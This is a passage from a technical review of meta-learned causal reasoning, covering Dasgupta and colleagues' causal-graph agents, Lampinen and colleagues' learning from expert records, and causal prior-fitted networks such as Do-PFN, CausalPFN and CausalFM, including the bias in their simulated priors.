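
The researchers compared these agents with an "associative baseline", which was given the exact correlations in each graph and picked the node with the highest expected value given that the quiz node was observed at −5. In the example above, it would pick X5. The agent that chose its own conditional samples earned significantly more than this baseline, despite seeing only four samples per graph (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap). Agents with ordinary samples did worse than the conditional agent, though they improved when episodes were four times as long.

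Dasgupta and colleagues then divided the test episodes by whether the quiz node had any parents. If a node has no parents, observing it at −5 and setting it to −5 have the same implications, so causal reasoning brings no advantage. The agent beat the baseline only when the quiz node had parents, as one would expect if it was reasoning causally.

The workshop paper reports that, among the cases with parents, the agent was significantly better than the baseline only when no hidden confounder was involved. This too fits the theory, since observation alone cannot in general separate a variable's effect from that of an unseen common cause.

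### Learning from interventions

In the second experiment, picking a node during the information phase actually set its value to 5. In the example, an agent that sets X2 to 5 sees X3 fall to about −5 while X4 and X5 stay near 0, which shows that only X3 responds to X2.

Across all test episodes, the agent with interventions did only marginally better than the one with conditional samples (p = 0.06), which is weak evidence of a difference. The difference was much clearer when a hidden confounder affected the quiz node (p = 10⁻⁵). The workshop paper reports performance close to that of a baseline that knew the true graph, with or without such a confounder.

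The original paper says that interventions helped only where there was a hidden confounder, but the workshop paper acknowledges that the agent with interventions also did better where there was none. In theory, conditional samples should be enough in those cases. The workshop paper attributes the advantage to a shortcut in the task, which also affects how much the results can show about causal reasoning.

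### Counterfactual questions

In the third experiment, the agent had to work out what would have happened in the last information step if the environment had set a different node. Unlike the other quizzes, this one kept the random noise from that step. For example, to estimate how healthy a person's heart would have been with more exercise, the standard method is to predict its health from the person's age and actual exercise, then subtract that prediction from the health observed. The remainder is specific to that person, and is added to a new prediction made with more exercise.

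In the example graph, suppose the last information step set X5 to 5, and the agent saw X2 at 0.12 and X3 at −0.05. In the quiz, the agent must choose a node as if X4 had been set to −5 instead. That would have pushed X5 to about −5, but X2 and X3 don't depend on X4 or X5 and would have kept their values, so X2 is the best choice. If the noise were resampled, the agent would have no reason to prefer X2 to X3, since both have an expected value of 0.

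The counterfactual agent earned more reward than the interventional agent (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵), but only in episodes with ties like this one. Most ties occur near 0, so the extra reward is about the size of the noise, roughly a tenth of a point, whereas a good causal choice can be worth 5 points. The counterfactual agent did use the noise, but in cases like the example it only has to remember which node was higher.

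### Choosing what to test

In all three experiments, agents that picked their own nodes in the information phase earned more than agents whose nodes were picked at random. The difference was small with conditional samples (p = 0.003) and larger with interventions, where the agent that picked its own nodes earned close to the maximum. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the agents made "tailored, non-random choices" about which data to gather.

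The agents' choices were certainly not random, but they may not have been tailored to the graph. With four steps and four visible nodes, an agent could test every node once by going through them in a fixed order. An agent picking at random would leave any given node untested in (3/4)⁴, or 32%, of episodes, and would have to guess whenever the quiz fell on an untested node. A fixed order would therefore beat random picking without adapting to the graph. To show that the agents design experiments, the researchers would have needed fewer steps than nodes, or a comparison with the fixed order.

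### Did the agents learn do-calculus?

The original paper's summary says that the agents learned "to perform do-calculus", which cannot be literally true because do-calculus starts from a known graph and the agents had none. The workshop paper notes this in a footnote and claims only "a form of causal reasoning". The more interesting question is whether the agents learned a general ability to infer causal effects from evidence, or something narrower.

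The main reason for doubt is that every quiz in training was an intervention. Even the "observational" agent took at least two million quizzes during training, and each reward came from a graph in which the environment had set a node. The agent learned from observation alone only in the inner loop. In the outer loop, it could learn which patterns of observations tend to precede which intervention results. The theory of meta-learning predicts that an agent trained this way will learn to pick the node with the highest expected value given everything it has seen, averaged over the training graphs. That is the correct answer to a causal question, but the agent can reach it by fitting a curve to the results of past interventions.

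The associative baseline had no such training. Its score is the best possible only for a learner that treats the quiz as an observation, though Dasgupta and colleagues call it the best possible with associative reasoning. An entirely associative learner could still discover that its correlations are misleading in quizzes, and by how much.

The family of graphs also has regularities that make this easier, such as the order of the nodes. Arrows run only from lower to higher numbers, and the papers describe no shuffling of the agent's inputs, so an agent could learn that a quiz on X4 never changes X2 or X3. The baseline doesn't use this rule and predicts that a node's parents will change along with it. An agent that had learned only this rule would beat the baseline when the quiz node had visible parents but not when it had none, much as the real agent did.

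Another regularity is that the arrow weights and the noise are the same throughout. Suppose two visible nodes, A and B, rise together, and A is observed at 5. If A causes B with a weight of 1, B is near 5. If a hidden cause drives both with a weight of 1, B is near 2.5. A single conditional sample can therefore sometimes expose a hidden confounder. This would not work in most real problems, where the strengths of effects and the amount of noise are unknown. The agents do not seem to have exploited this regularity much, since they did no better than the baseline where there was confounding.

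Only agents that can intervene can use the shortcut described in the workshop paper. Effects in these graphs are linear, so setting a node to −5 produces the same values as setting it to 5, with the signs reversed. An agent can set each visible node to 5 once and remember which other node fell furthest each time. If the quiz then sets one of those nodes to −5, the agent picks the node it remembers for that intervention. In the example, it would remember that setting X2 to 5 sent X3 to −5, and pick X3. This strategy is nearly optimal and doesn't require the agent to infer the graph. Dasgupta and colleagues chose −5 for the quiz to stop agents from memorising the results of the information phase, but reversing the sign did not prevent this.

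The held-out graphs were also less new to this agent than they appear. X1 stays near 0 during an intervention, whichever arrows leave it, so only the six possible arrows among the visible nodes affect the average response. Those arrows allow 3⁶ = 729 patterns of response, each shared by 81 graphs. The researchers held out 12 groups of relabelled graphs, but the 81 graphs with a given pattern always fall into at least 15 such groups, so every pattern still occurred in training.

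Two experiments went beyond the basic family. The first used six-node graphs, of which there are about 14 million. Counterfactual agents again did best, followed by interventional, conditional and observational agents. The second used non-linear effects, and the interventional agent again did much better than agents that could only observe. Under the published formula, a node with one parent and a weight of 1 averages 30 when the parent is at 5 and 20 when it is at −5. Reversing the sign would fail here, but an agent could still remember which node responded most. Both experiments used newly trained agents, so neither tests whether an agent can transfer what it learned to a different family.

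All of this evidence is behavioural, and several different procedures would produce the same choices. Behaviour can be more informative if the tests are broad enough. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of how its data arise, however it was trained. *General agents contain world models* (2025) restates the theorem as requiring the agent to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment. Dasgupta and colleagues tested their agents only on graphs from the training family, so the theorem does not apply.

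The agents' networks were given "no notion of causality", but their environment had one built in, because the actions it offered were themselves interventions. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, points out that an agent in a physical environment does not usually have an "intervene on X" action. It can move and push things, and would have to learn which sequences of movements change one variable without disturbing the others.

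These experiments therefore support the weak reading of the replacement claim. The agents learned an inference procedure that worked on graphs they had never seen, but the researchers' simulator supplied the hypotheses, including what an intervention does.

### The case for learning from end to end

Dasgupta and colleagues give three reasons to prefer meta-training an agent to using formal methods. First, an agent trained end to end can learn whatever representation is most useful for the task. Formal methods usually estimate the causal graph in one stage and compute effects from it in another, so the simplifying assumptions of the first stage are not chosen with the final question in mind. Second, the agent's inference is amortised, which makes it fast. Third, the agent learns to gather and interpret data together, so each can suit the other.

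These are good reasons, but the paper does not measure the advantage. Its baselines knew either the exact correlations or the true graph, and none had to estimate a graph from four samples. Separating the stages also has a benefit, because an analyst can use an estimated graph for questions that nobody had in mind when collecting the data, while these agents could only answer the kind of quiz they had trained on. In the workshop paper, the researchers say they do not aim to offer a new algorithm for causal inference, and they put more weight on similarities to how people learn about causes.

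### Training an agent to draw the graph

Sauter, Acar and François-Lavet (2022), in *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery*, compared their agent with formal methods. The agent had to draw the causal graph as well as act on it. At each step it could intervene by setting a variable, wait for another ordinary sample, or add, delete or reverse an arrow in its current graph. It lost a point at the end of an episode for every missing or wrong arrow, and earned a small bonus for each intervention.

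The first test left little room for shortcuts. The agent had to distinguish a graph in which X0 causes both X1 and X2 from one in which X0 causes X1, which causes X2. The two graphs produce identical observations, even after setting X0 or X2. Only setting X1 distinguishes them, because X2 then changes in the second graph but not in the first. The agent learned to set X1 without any bonus for intervening, and then drew the right graph every time. The choice of experiment clearly mattered here, although with only two graphs the agent could have learned one fixed test.

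For the main experiment, Sauter and colleagues trained the agent on random graphs with random effect strengths and noise levels. They compared it with three established algorithms on 50 held-out systems of each size. The average number of wrong arrows was:

| Method | 3 variables | 4 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 4.43 | 4.80 |
| DCDI | 2.94 | 4.44 |
| ENCO | 3.18 | 3.74 |
| NOTEARS | 2.50 | 3.72 |
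| Meta-trained agent | 1.28 | 3.60 |

The agent took about 25 milliseconds per graph, while the other methods can take minutes. It also needed far less data, making about 17 interventions per system, while DCDI and ENCO received 3,333 samples for each variable. When the researchers gave the other algorithms about as little data as the agent had, its lead over DCDI and NOTEARS grew. This lead depended on interventions. A version of the agent that could only observe made 2.6 errors on three variables, no better than NOTEARS, which also uses only observations.

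With four variables, the lead is very small. The difference is statistically significant, but 3.60 errors is a poor result when a random graph gives 4.80. ENCO also scored worse than Sauter and colleagues expected, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform. The three-variable systems came from at most seven different graphs.

The agent also chose its experiments oddly. In the three-variable systems, it made 64% of its interventions on the first variable, 36% on the third, and none on the second, although it had intervened on the second earlier in training. The researchers suspect that the mix of training graphs led it to stop. If so, the agent had learned a habit that worked on average but would fail on a system that required testing the second variable.

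The researchers expect difficulty with realistic problems, because the number of actions grows with the square of the number of variables, from 22 for three variables to 1,161 for twenty. They also note that training needs many systems whose true causal graph is known. Few such systems exist in the real world, which is a serious obstacle to the strong version of the replacement claim.

### Learning to experiment from an expert's records

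The agents described so far learned by intervening and collecting rewards. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to experiment just by imitating records of someone else's experiments. They compared this to learning to be a scientist from a textbook.

They argue that it is possible in principle. Suppose the expert in the records always sets every variable once, then uses the results to reach a goal. The first part is a fixed sequence of actions, which is easy to imitate. An agent that carries it out on a new system will have all the information it needs. For the second part, the agent has to learn from the records how the expert's choices depend on the results.

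Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the actions of an expert in experiments with five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in every episode. The expert set each variable in turn and then, when told which variable to maximise, chose the best intervention. The researchers removed every graph in which D affected E, even indirectly, from the training data, then tested the transformer on graphs in which D was the strongest influence on E.

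This test is more demanding than Dasgupta and colleagues' test on held-out graphs. The network had a separate input and a separate action for each variable, so it could not treat "D affects E" as another case of "A affects B". In training, setting D had never affected E. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward.

The researchers also checked for shortcuts like the one in the 2019 task by comparing the agent's choices with those of four rules. One rule repeats the intervention that gave the target its highest value. Another finds the intervention that changed the target most, and reverses its sign if the change was downwards. The other two rely on correlations. All four often agree with the expert, but the agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched those of any rule. At test time the agent had to intervene, because observation alone was not enough.

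In a second version, only five of the ten variables mattered, and a cue showed which five. The agent learned to test exactly those, including in combinations it had never seen. It therefore adapted its experiments to the problem to some extent, but in response to the cue rather than the results of its earlier tests.

Lampinen and colleagues also built a visual task in which reward depended on an object being the odd one out in colour, shape or texture. The agent could transform objects to find out which of the three mattered. It learned better when it was also trained to predict short explanations, such as that shape was the relevant feature. In a related test, the rewarded object in training was always unique in all three ways, so only the explanations indicated which one determined the reward. Agents generalised according to whichever feature their explanations had mentioned.

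The researchers then gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, a text version of the task with four worked examples. The relevant feature was always one of two in the examples and the third in the test. The model succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also chosen examples that worked well, so the experiment tested what the model could do with good prompts.

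Lampinen and colleagues present these results as a partial answer to Judea Pearl, the developer of do-calculus, who argues that a system trained only to fit observed data cannot get beyond association, whatever its objective. They reply that a system can receive data passively even when the data isn't purely observational. A record of an experiment, for example, contains the results of interventions, and a reader can learn from them. Text on the internet contains many such records, including scientific papers and descriptions of people debugging programs. This doesn't refute Pearl's argument about purely observational data, but it limits how far the argument applies to language models.

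The result is compatible with the warning by Ortega and colleagues that a network can't in general learn to act from an expert's demonstrations alone, because the expert may know something that the network does not. Here the expert worked out the graph from its own experiments, which were in the record, so the network had access to the evidence behind every choice. Many real records leave out part of what the expert knew, and the warning still applies to them.

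### Causal reasoning in context

More recent studies have examined which parts of causal reasoning a network learns, and how. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, returned to the kind of question in the third experiment of 2019. In their main task, each sequence contains examples of an input x and an output y = βx + u, where β is the same throughout the sequence and u is noise that differs between examples. The network must say what y would have been in one of the examples if x had been different. The answer simplifies to

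new y = old y + β(new x − old x)

If β is 2 and the example has x = 3 and y = 7, then x = 5 would have given 7 + 2 × (5 − 3) = 11. The noise in that example was 1, but the network doesn't have to compute it. It only has to copy the right example, estimate β from the whole sequence and combine the two. Miller and colleagues proved that a similar simplification holds for many other functions, if one can recover the noise from x and y.

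A transformer, an LSTM and two other recurrent networks all learned the task, and the transformer needed the fewest examples. Transformers without attention, the component that can copy information from earlier in the sequence, failed completely. Deeper networks and more varied training data both reduced the error, including on sequences drawn from a different distribution than the training data. These results show concretely how a network could answer counterfactual questions without a general theory of them. But x caused y in every sequence, so the networks never had to learn which variable was the cause.

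Other researchers have looked inside networks for causal structure, which could supply the evidence that rewards cannot. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) attributes the transformers' ability to track this evidence to a mechanism that stays the same across contexts. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (2026) examined TabPFN, a network trained on synthetic tables, using 300 artificial systems with known causal graphs. From the fourth of its twelve layers onwards, the network's attention reliably indicated which variables directly caused the one it was predicting.

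Two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether ordinary prediction training teaches transformers causal structure. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers to predict future values of several time series, then recovered the causal graph by measuring how sensitive each prediction was to each past value. In difficult cases, this method was more accurate than leading causal discovery algorithms. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) found that transformers trained to predict the next token also rely on causally irrelevant tokens, even with more data or larger models. As a result, they generalise badly when conditions change, and Arpit had to alter the training method to fix this.

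The difference in settings may explain part of this disagreement. In a time series, causes come before effects, so a network that predicts the future from the past already has the direction of every causal link, whereas a text can mention an effect before its cause. A network can also respond most strongly to the true causes and still give some weight to irrelevant inputs, which would be enough to produce errors in new conditions.

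If two causal graphs fit all the observations equally well, the observations leave their prior odds unchanged, and no amount of training removes this ambiguity. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proves a related limit for language models, both when they are fine-tuned and when they learn from examples in the prompt. It proposes prompting the model to predict the effects of particular interventions, then using a separate Bayesian program to update the probabilities of the candidate graphs. This worked better than fine-tuning on problems with up to 24 variables. But it reintroduces a hand-written inference procedure, and it relies on the language model's predictions about interventions rather than experiments on the system.

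### Learned experiments in larger systems

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, trained a small language model to choose useful experiments. The model receives the causal graph and must find out how strongly and in what way each variable depends on its causes. At each step it proposes four interventions. The system tries each on a copy of the current estimates, and the model learns to prefer the most useful proposal to the least useful.

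On a system with five variables, the median error after training was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a hand-designed Bayesian method with the same number of interventions. On 30 variables, the error was 1.95, compared with about 5.80 for three simpler strategies. The model directed 99.8% of its interventions at the causes of variables with more than one cause. This is the recommended strategy in causal theory, because learning how two causes combine requires varying them separately.

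Cooper and Velasquez describe this strategy as emerging purely from experience, but the model also had help from its prompt, which listed the causes of every variable and the current error for each, and from a reward formula that favoured variables the estimates predicted badly. Trying out a proposal also uses data from the real system, so a scientist would have to run four experiments to choose one. Because the model trains on the system it is studying, its prior comes from the text it learned from earlier, not from a family of similar causal problems.

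General-purpose language models without such training have been worse at running experiments than at interpreting the results. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) gave language-model agents systems with 6 to 18 variables and asked them to find the direct causes of one variable. When the agents received a suitable set of experimental results, they usually reached the right conclusion. When they had to run the experiments themselves, they often failed to vary one possible cause while controlling the others, and they left much of the problem uninvestigated in larger systems.

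*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) limited the number of interventions agents could make and scored them on the causal arrows they recovered. A classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. Newer models have since replaced both language models. Random graphs scored 23.6%, which suggests that the benchmark needs adjusting, and Deb and colleagues present their results more as a check on the benchmark than as a verdict on the models. The classical algorithm tended to propose too few arrows and the language models too many, so the language models' errors came partly from claiming effects that their experiments had not established.

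## Causal estimators trained on simulated data

Unlike many of the agents in the previous section, people with a causal question often cannot run experiments and have only a table of records collected for another purpose. Since 2025, several groups have trained networks on simulated data to estimate causal effects from such tables. Comparing these networks with estimators that statisticians have refined over decades is a practical test of learned priors.

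### How a prior-fitted network works

A prior-fitted network trains on synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior, then makes predictions about a real dataset without further training. Its builders take four steps:

1. Write a simulator of datasets. Each run picks a random process, such as which columns depend on which and through what functions, and draws a table of rows from it.
2. Hide the outcome in some rows and train a transformer to predict it from the other rows, using log-loss.
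3. Repeat this over millions of simulated tables.
4. Give the trained network a real table with some outcomes missing. It predicts them in a single pass, with its weights fixed.

This setup is the same as the coin experiment, except that the network trains on tables instead of tosses. The same theorem applies, so a fully trained network makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian who uses the simulator as the prior.

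The best-known example is TabPFN, which first appeared in 2022 and predicts a missing column in ordinary tables, such as patient records. According to *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), it met with scepticism at first, then produced impressive results on real benchmarks after training only on synthetic data. TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 followed in 2026. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes prior-fitted networks as the state of the art for predicting from tables. Their predictions also work well as inputs to causal estimators. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) builds a standard causal estimator on TabPFN-3.5. On one benchmark, its mean squared error was 1.11, against 8.30 for causal forests, an established method that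 is trained from scratch on each dataset.

### Three causal versions

Given records of exercise and heart health, TabPFN can forecast the heart health of someone who exercises, but the forecast mixes the effect of exercise with the effect of age, as in the earlier example. A causal version needs a different training target. The simulator contains the whole process that generates the records, so it can produce this target by rerunning the process with exercise set to a chosen value. The network must then predict the result of that intervention from the ordinary records alone, much as Dasgupta and colleagues' observational agents did in their quizzes.

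Robertson and colleagues tested whether the training target matters by training a control network, "Dont-PFN", on the same simulated processes but with ordinary outcomes as the target. It was significantly worse at predicting the results of interventions.

The causal networks Do-PFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM all appeared in June 2025. They differ mainly in their simulators' assumptions about hidden confounders, which are not shown in the table.

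| Network | Hidden confounding in the simulator | What the network outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Allowed, among many other causal structures | The distribution of a person's outcome if someone set their treatment |
| CausalPFN | Ruled out | A distribution for the average outcome of similar people, with and without treatment |
| CausalFM | Ruled out in one version, allowed in two others where an extra variable makes the effect recoverable | The distribution of the difference that treatment makes |

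Do-PFN is a small model, with 7.3 million weights, trained in 48 hours on one graphics card. Robertson and colleagues tested it on six types of causal graph, with 100 datasets of each. It estimated effects significantly more accurately than standard causal methods, and about as accurately as methods that received the true graph. In the one type where a hidden confounder made the exact effect impossible to recover, its uncertainty was suitably wide. But the test datasets came from much the same kind of simulator as the training data. Two other tests used real records of smartphone sales and law school admissions, with "correct" answers computed from a widely accepted graph. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Do-PFN's performance elsewhere depends critically on how well the simulator captures real causal complexity.

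The simulator in *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) starts with a table, either synthetic or one of 337 real ones from a public library. It picks some columns as people's characteristics and relabels two others as the expected outcomes with and without treatment. In a table about houses, for example, price might become a person's expected health score with exercise, and floor area the expected score without it. The simulator then assigns treatment at random and shows the network only the outcome that matches the assigned treatment. The probability of treatment depends only on the chosen characteristics, so the table always records every confounder.

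Balazadeh and colleagues compared CausalPFN with twelve standard estimators on 310 datasets with known effects. CausalPFN had the best average rank for effects on individuals, 2.3 against 3.6 for the next best method. For the average effect over a whole population, it came a close third. The overall ranking depends heavily on one source, because 200 of the 310 datasets are versions of Lalonde, a benchmark based on a study of job training. On a different benchmark, ACIC 2016, several standard methods did better. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the Lalonde benchmark rules out hidden confounding by construction. Good results on Lalonde therefore show that CausalPFN estimates well when there is no hidden confounding, as it assumes, but they cannot test that assumption.

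*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalFM, which has a separate simulator for each of three situations. The first rules out hidden confounding. The second allows it but requires an instrument, a variable that affects treatment and can affect the outcome only through treatment. If the treatment is exercise, a gym voucher sent to random households could be the instrument. The third requires a measured intermediate step, such as physical fitness, through which the whole effect of exercise passes.

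In tests by Ma and colleagues, CausalFM had the lowest average error in the first and third situations. It also did best with two-valued instruments, with an error of 0.422 against 0.427 for the next-best method, but with continuous instruments DeepIV had a lower error (0.516 against 0.579). Most of these gaps are much smaller than the variation between datasets, so CausalFM seems to perform about as well as methods that train separately on every dataset.

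### Whether to allow for hidden confounders

Ma and colleagues object to Do-PFN's broad simulator. Suppose it produces two kinds of world equally often. In one, exercise raises a health score by 2 points and there is no hidden confounder. In the other, exercise raises it by 1 point and a hidden confounder accounts for the rest of the correlation. If both worlds generate exactly the same records, data cannot change the odds between them, so the average estimate stays at 1.5, which is wrong in both worlds, however many rows there are. Ma and colleagues prove that a prior that includes such worlds cannot guarantee convergence to the true effect, except in special cases where the errors cancel.

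Robertson and colleagues do not claim that Do-PFN can recover every effect. They want its output to show the uncertainty, here by spreading probability over both 1 and 2. That is reasonable when the user cannot rule out a hidden confounder, though the even split comes entirely from the simulator. With CausalFM, the user instead chooses the situation from knowledge of the subject. A user who wrongly rules out hidden confounding will get a confident estimate of 2 when the truth is 1.

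### How the networks compare in outside tests

Jung and colleagues tested all three networks in September 2026. They simulated 40 worlds and gave the estimators four versions of each, which had the same true effects but revealed different extra variables. TabPFN-3.5 combined with an explicit causal formula had the lowest error in three versions. CausalFM had the lowest error in the fourth, which supplied an instrument.

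They then reversed the direction of the confounding without changing the effects, and CausalPFN's estimates shifted by a relatively large amount. When they doubled the effects, Do-PFN's estimates did not change accordingly. Some of these tests used situations outside the networks' training, so part of the failure is unsurprising.

The established benchmarks suit CausalPFN better, since they satisfy its assumption. Mean squared errors for effects on individuals were:

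| Method | ACIC 2016 | Lalonde-PSID (millions) | Lalonde-CPS (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 with X-learner | 1.11 | 456 | 145 |
| TabPFN-3.5 with DR-learner | 1.17 | 42.8 | 15.3 |
| CausalPFN | 3.24 | 44.0 | 11.2 |
| CausalFM | 23.56 | 423 | 85.6 |
| Do-PFN | 31.48 | 373 | 80.6 |
| Causal forest | 8.30 | 439 | 96.3 |
| CFRNet | 11.43 | 18.4 | 18.7 |

The X-learner and DR-learner are two standard methods for turning predictions into effect estimates, and CFRNet is a neural network that is trained from scratch on each dataset. CausalPFN performs well here, but the other two causal networks do not. Ma and colleagues found CausalFM slightly more accurate than CausalPFN on their own semi-synthetic version of the job-training study behind Lalonde-PSID, but here CausalFM's error on Lalonde-PSID is about ten times CausalPFN's. The ranking can therefore depend on who simulates the outcomes.

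The first two rows use the same predictor, yet their errors on Lalonde-PSID also differ tenfold. Even with a strong learned prior for tables, choosing the right causal recipe was still necessary. Jung and colleagues also ran the estimators on outcomes that three randomised trials had measured before treatment began, where the true effect must be zero. TabPFN with a third recipe did best on two trials and CausalFM did best on the other. A method that is biased towards finding no effect will do well on such a test, which may be why CausalFM looks so much better there.

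### Prior-induced confounding bias

Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), a team that included creators of both CausalPFN and CausalFM, reported a problem that arises even when the table records every confounder. In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, they measured how strongly confounded the simulated training data were by subtracting the raw difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people from the true average effect in each dataset. Across 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from each simulator they examined, the results clustered around zero.

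Suppose that people who exercise score 5 points higher on heart health than people who don't, with 2 points due to exercise and 3 due to being younger. The measure, which is the true effect minus the raw difference, is then 2 − 5 = −3. If values this far from zero were rare in a network's training data, its prior strongly favours effects close to the raw difference. This can pull its estimate from 2 towards 5, even though the table includes everyone's age.

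The expectation of weak confounding is an unintended result of how the data are simulated. A simulator typically draws one random function for who gets treated and another for the outcome. Strong confounding requires the same characteristics to drive both, which seldom happens when the two functions are drawn independently. Statisticians had already found the same bias in older Bayesian methods with flexible priors.

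With some very irregular priors, the bias never goes away, however much data there is. With smoother priors, it shrinks as data is added, but possibly more slowly than the random error, which falls with the square root of the number of rows. For example, if the bias is 0.1 and the interval is plus or minus 0.2 around the estimate, the interval covers the truth. With a hundred times as many rows, the interval narrows to plus or minus 0.02. If the bias falls only with the fourth root of the number of rows, it is still about 0.03, so the estimate is more accurate but its interval now misses the truth.

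Melnychuk and colleagues could not calculate the exact size of this bias in existing networks. They acknowledge that CausalPFN and CausalFM may have learned to correct for it, since they were trained on causal problems. But they showed directly that the training data are skewed in the wrong direction for heavily confounded problems.

### Corrections after and during training

Their remedy borrows a formula from classical statistics. Let a be 1 for a treated person and 0 otherwise, y the person's outcome, π the probability that someone with their characteristics gets treated, and μ₁ and μ₀ the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. The corrected effect is the average over people of

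μ₁ − μ₀ + (a − π)/(π(1 − π)) · (y − μₐ)

The first part is the network's estimate. The second adds each person's prediction error, with more weight for people who received an unlikely treatment. If only one in five people of a certain age exercises, and one who does scores 3 points above the prediction, the correction adds 5 × 3 = 15 to that person's term, because the exerciser also stands in for four similar people who did not exercise. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in π and μ, so if each is about 0.1, the remaining error is about 0.01.

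Applying this correction to a Bayesian network requires samples of whole prediction functions. Melnychuk and colleagues obtain them by extending the dataset with simulated observations, a method related to the one Aswadi and colleagues used to recover a network's prior. They prove that the corrected uncertainty matches that of the best classical estimators in large samples if the network learns π and μ fast enough. For TabPFN, this held only approximately. The remaining error fell as the data grew but rose again beyond about 5,000 rows, apparently because TabPFN estimated treatment probabilities near 0 or 1 poorly.

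By October 2026 the correction had moved into training. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel, 2026) begins by showing why perfect training would not solve the problem. A network with the lowest possible average error under its prior can still converge slowly to the effect in a particular dataset. Even if the network outputs only the effect, its speed depends on how quickly the underlying functions can be learned from the data, and a more diverse prior can slow that learning.

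One proposed change adjusts the answers the network trains on, using the same kind of correction term as above. The other adjusts the simulator's prior in the direction that matters most for the effect of interest. Users get the benefit of either change without extra steps. The guarantees apply to a network that reproduces its Bayesian target exactly, so they don't cover training error.

### Supplying a partial graph or reporting bounds

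These corrections still assume that the table records every confounder. Users who doubt this can tell the network what they do know. "Use What You Know" (Danisman et al., 2026) uses a broad simulator like Do-PFN's but also accepts a partly filled-in table of which variables influence which (the causal graph). One network can therefore serve users who know all, some or none of the graph. This brings back hand-written hypotheses, but only where users have grounds for them.

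A second option is to report bounds instead of a single estimate. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes a dataset and a limit on the strength of hidden confounding, and returns lower and upper bounds on the average outcome under a given treatment. Bounds on the effect follow from these. The user can raise the limit to see when the conclusion changes, but still has to judge how much hidden confounding is plausible. In the example with effects of 1 and 2, such a network would return the range without indicating which end is likelier. Javurek and colleagues argue that the data can't support more than this, because any distribution inside the bounds comes purely from the simulator.

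Talupula and Sharma (2026), in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals*, present a network for industrial time series that estimates causal effects and the probability that the data can reveal an effect at all. They stress that this probability is a learned heuristic with no formal guarantees. Because the network learns it from simulated examples, it may not flag a problem unlike any in the simulator.

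### Has the expert's work only moved?

A sceptic can argue that these methods move the expert's work from writing down hypotheses and their probabilities to writing a simulator that fixes both. The builders' descriptions support this. Balazadeh and colleagues' diagram of the old and new workflows shows a domain expert in both, choosing an estimator in the old one and simulating data in the new one. Ma and colleagues leave the choice of causal situation to the practitioner. Ortega and colleagues, who favour meta-learning, say that it depends on skilful task design.

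Replacing a formula with a simulator may even make matters worse, because an expert can read the prior in a formula, while a simulator can contain assumptions that its designers never noticed. The simulators used to train the causal networks implied that confounding is usually weak. Their designers did not intend this assumption, and a separate study discovered it. A pretrained network also applies the same prior to every problem, from job training to medicine, while an expert might use different priors.

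In causal problems, data cannot correct some of the assumptions built into a simulator. For example, how much a drug's benefit varies between patients depends on whether the patients who would do well with the drug are the same ones who would do well without it. Even a randomised trial cannot show this, because each patient's outcome is observed either with the drug or without it, never both. If both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the benefit is 2 when the outcomes are uncorrelated and 0.2 when their correlation is 0.9. Danisman and colleagues train networks on both outcomes of every simulated patient, which improved accuracy in most of their tests. Data can favour the simulated processes that fit best, but among processes that fit equally well, the correlation depends only on the simulator.

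Defenders of the approach have three replies. The first is that simulating a process is much easier than inverting it. Three lines of code can simulate the exercise example by drawing an age, whether the person exercises (with a probability that depends on age), and a health score that depends on both. Working back from records to a distribution over all the functions that could have produced them normally takes a lot of computation, but Balazadeh and colleagues needed only samples from the prior. Classical methods for instrumental variables can involve solving difficult integral equations, which Ma and colleagues avoided by simulating interventions.

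This reply is sound, and it supports the weak reading of the replacement claim, on which someone still chooses the tasks. Javurek and colleagues' work on bounds is an exception. Running a simulated process forwards does not produce the bounds, so they had to solve an optimisation problem to create the training answers.

Another reply is that simulators can be far richer than the priors people can compute with. Bayesians often choose a convenient prior because a realistic one would be too slow, but a simulator built from random neural networks has no such limit. An expert who cannot say what shape a relationship takes can include thousands of shapes. This too is mainly a gain under the weak reading, though it also helps a little under the strong one, because it leaves fewer specific hypotheses for a person to choose.

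But a rich prior can still be lopsided, as the clustering of confounding around zero shows. A broad prior can also prevent convergence if it includes worlds that data cannot distinguish, and even among distinguishable worlds, a more diverse prior can slow learning. Balazadeh and colleagues recommend excluding the indistinguishable cases and then making the prior as broad as possible. Someone has to make a causal judgement about which cases to exclude.

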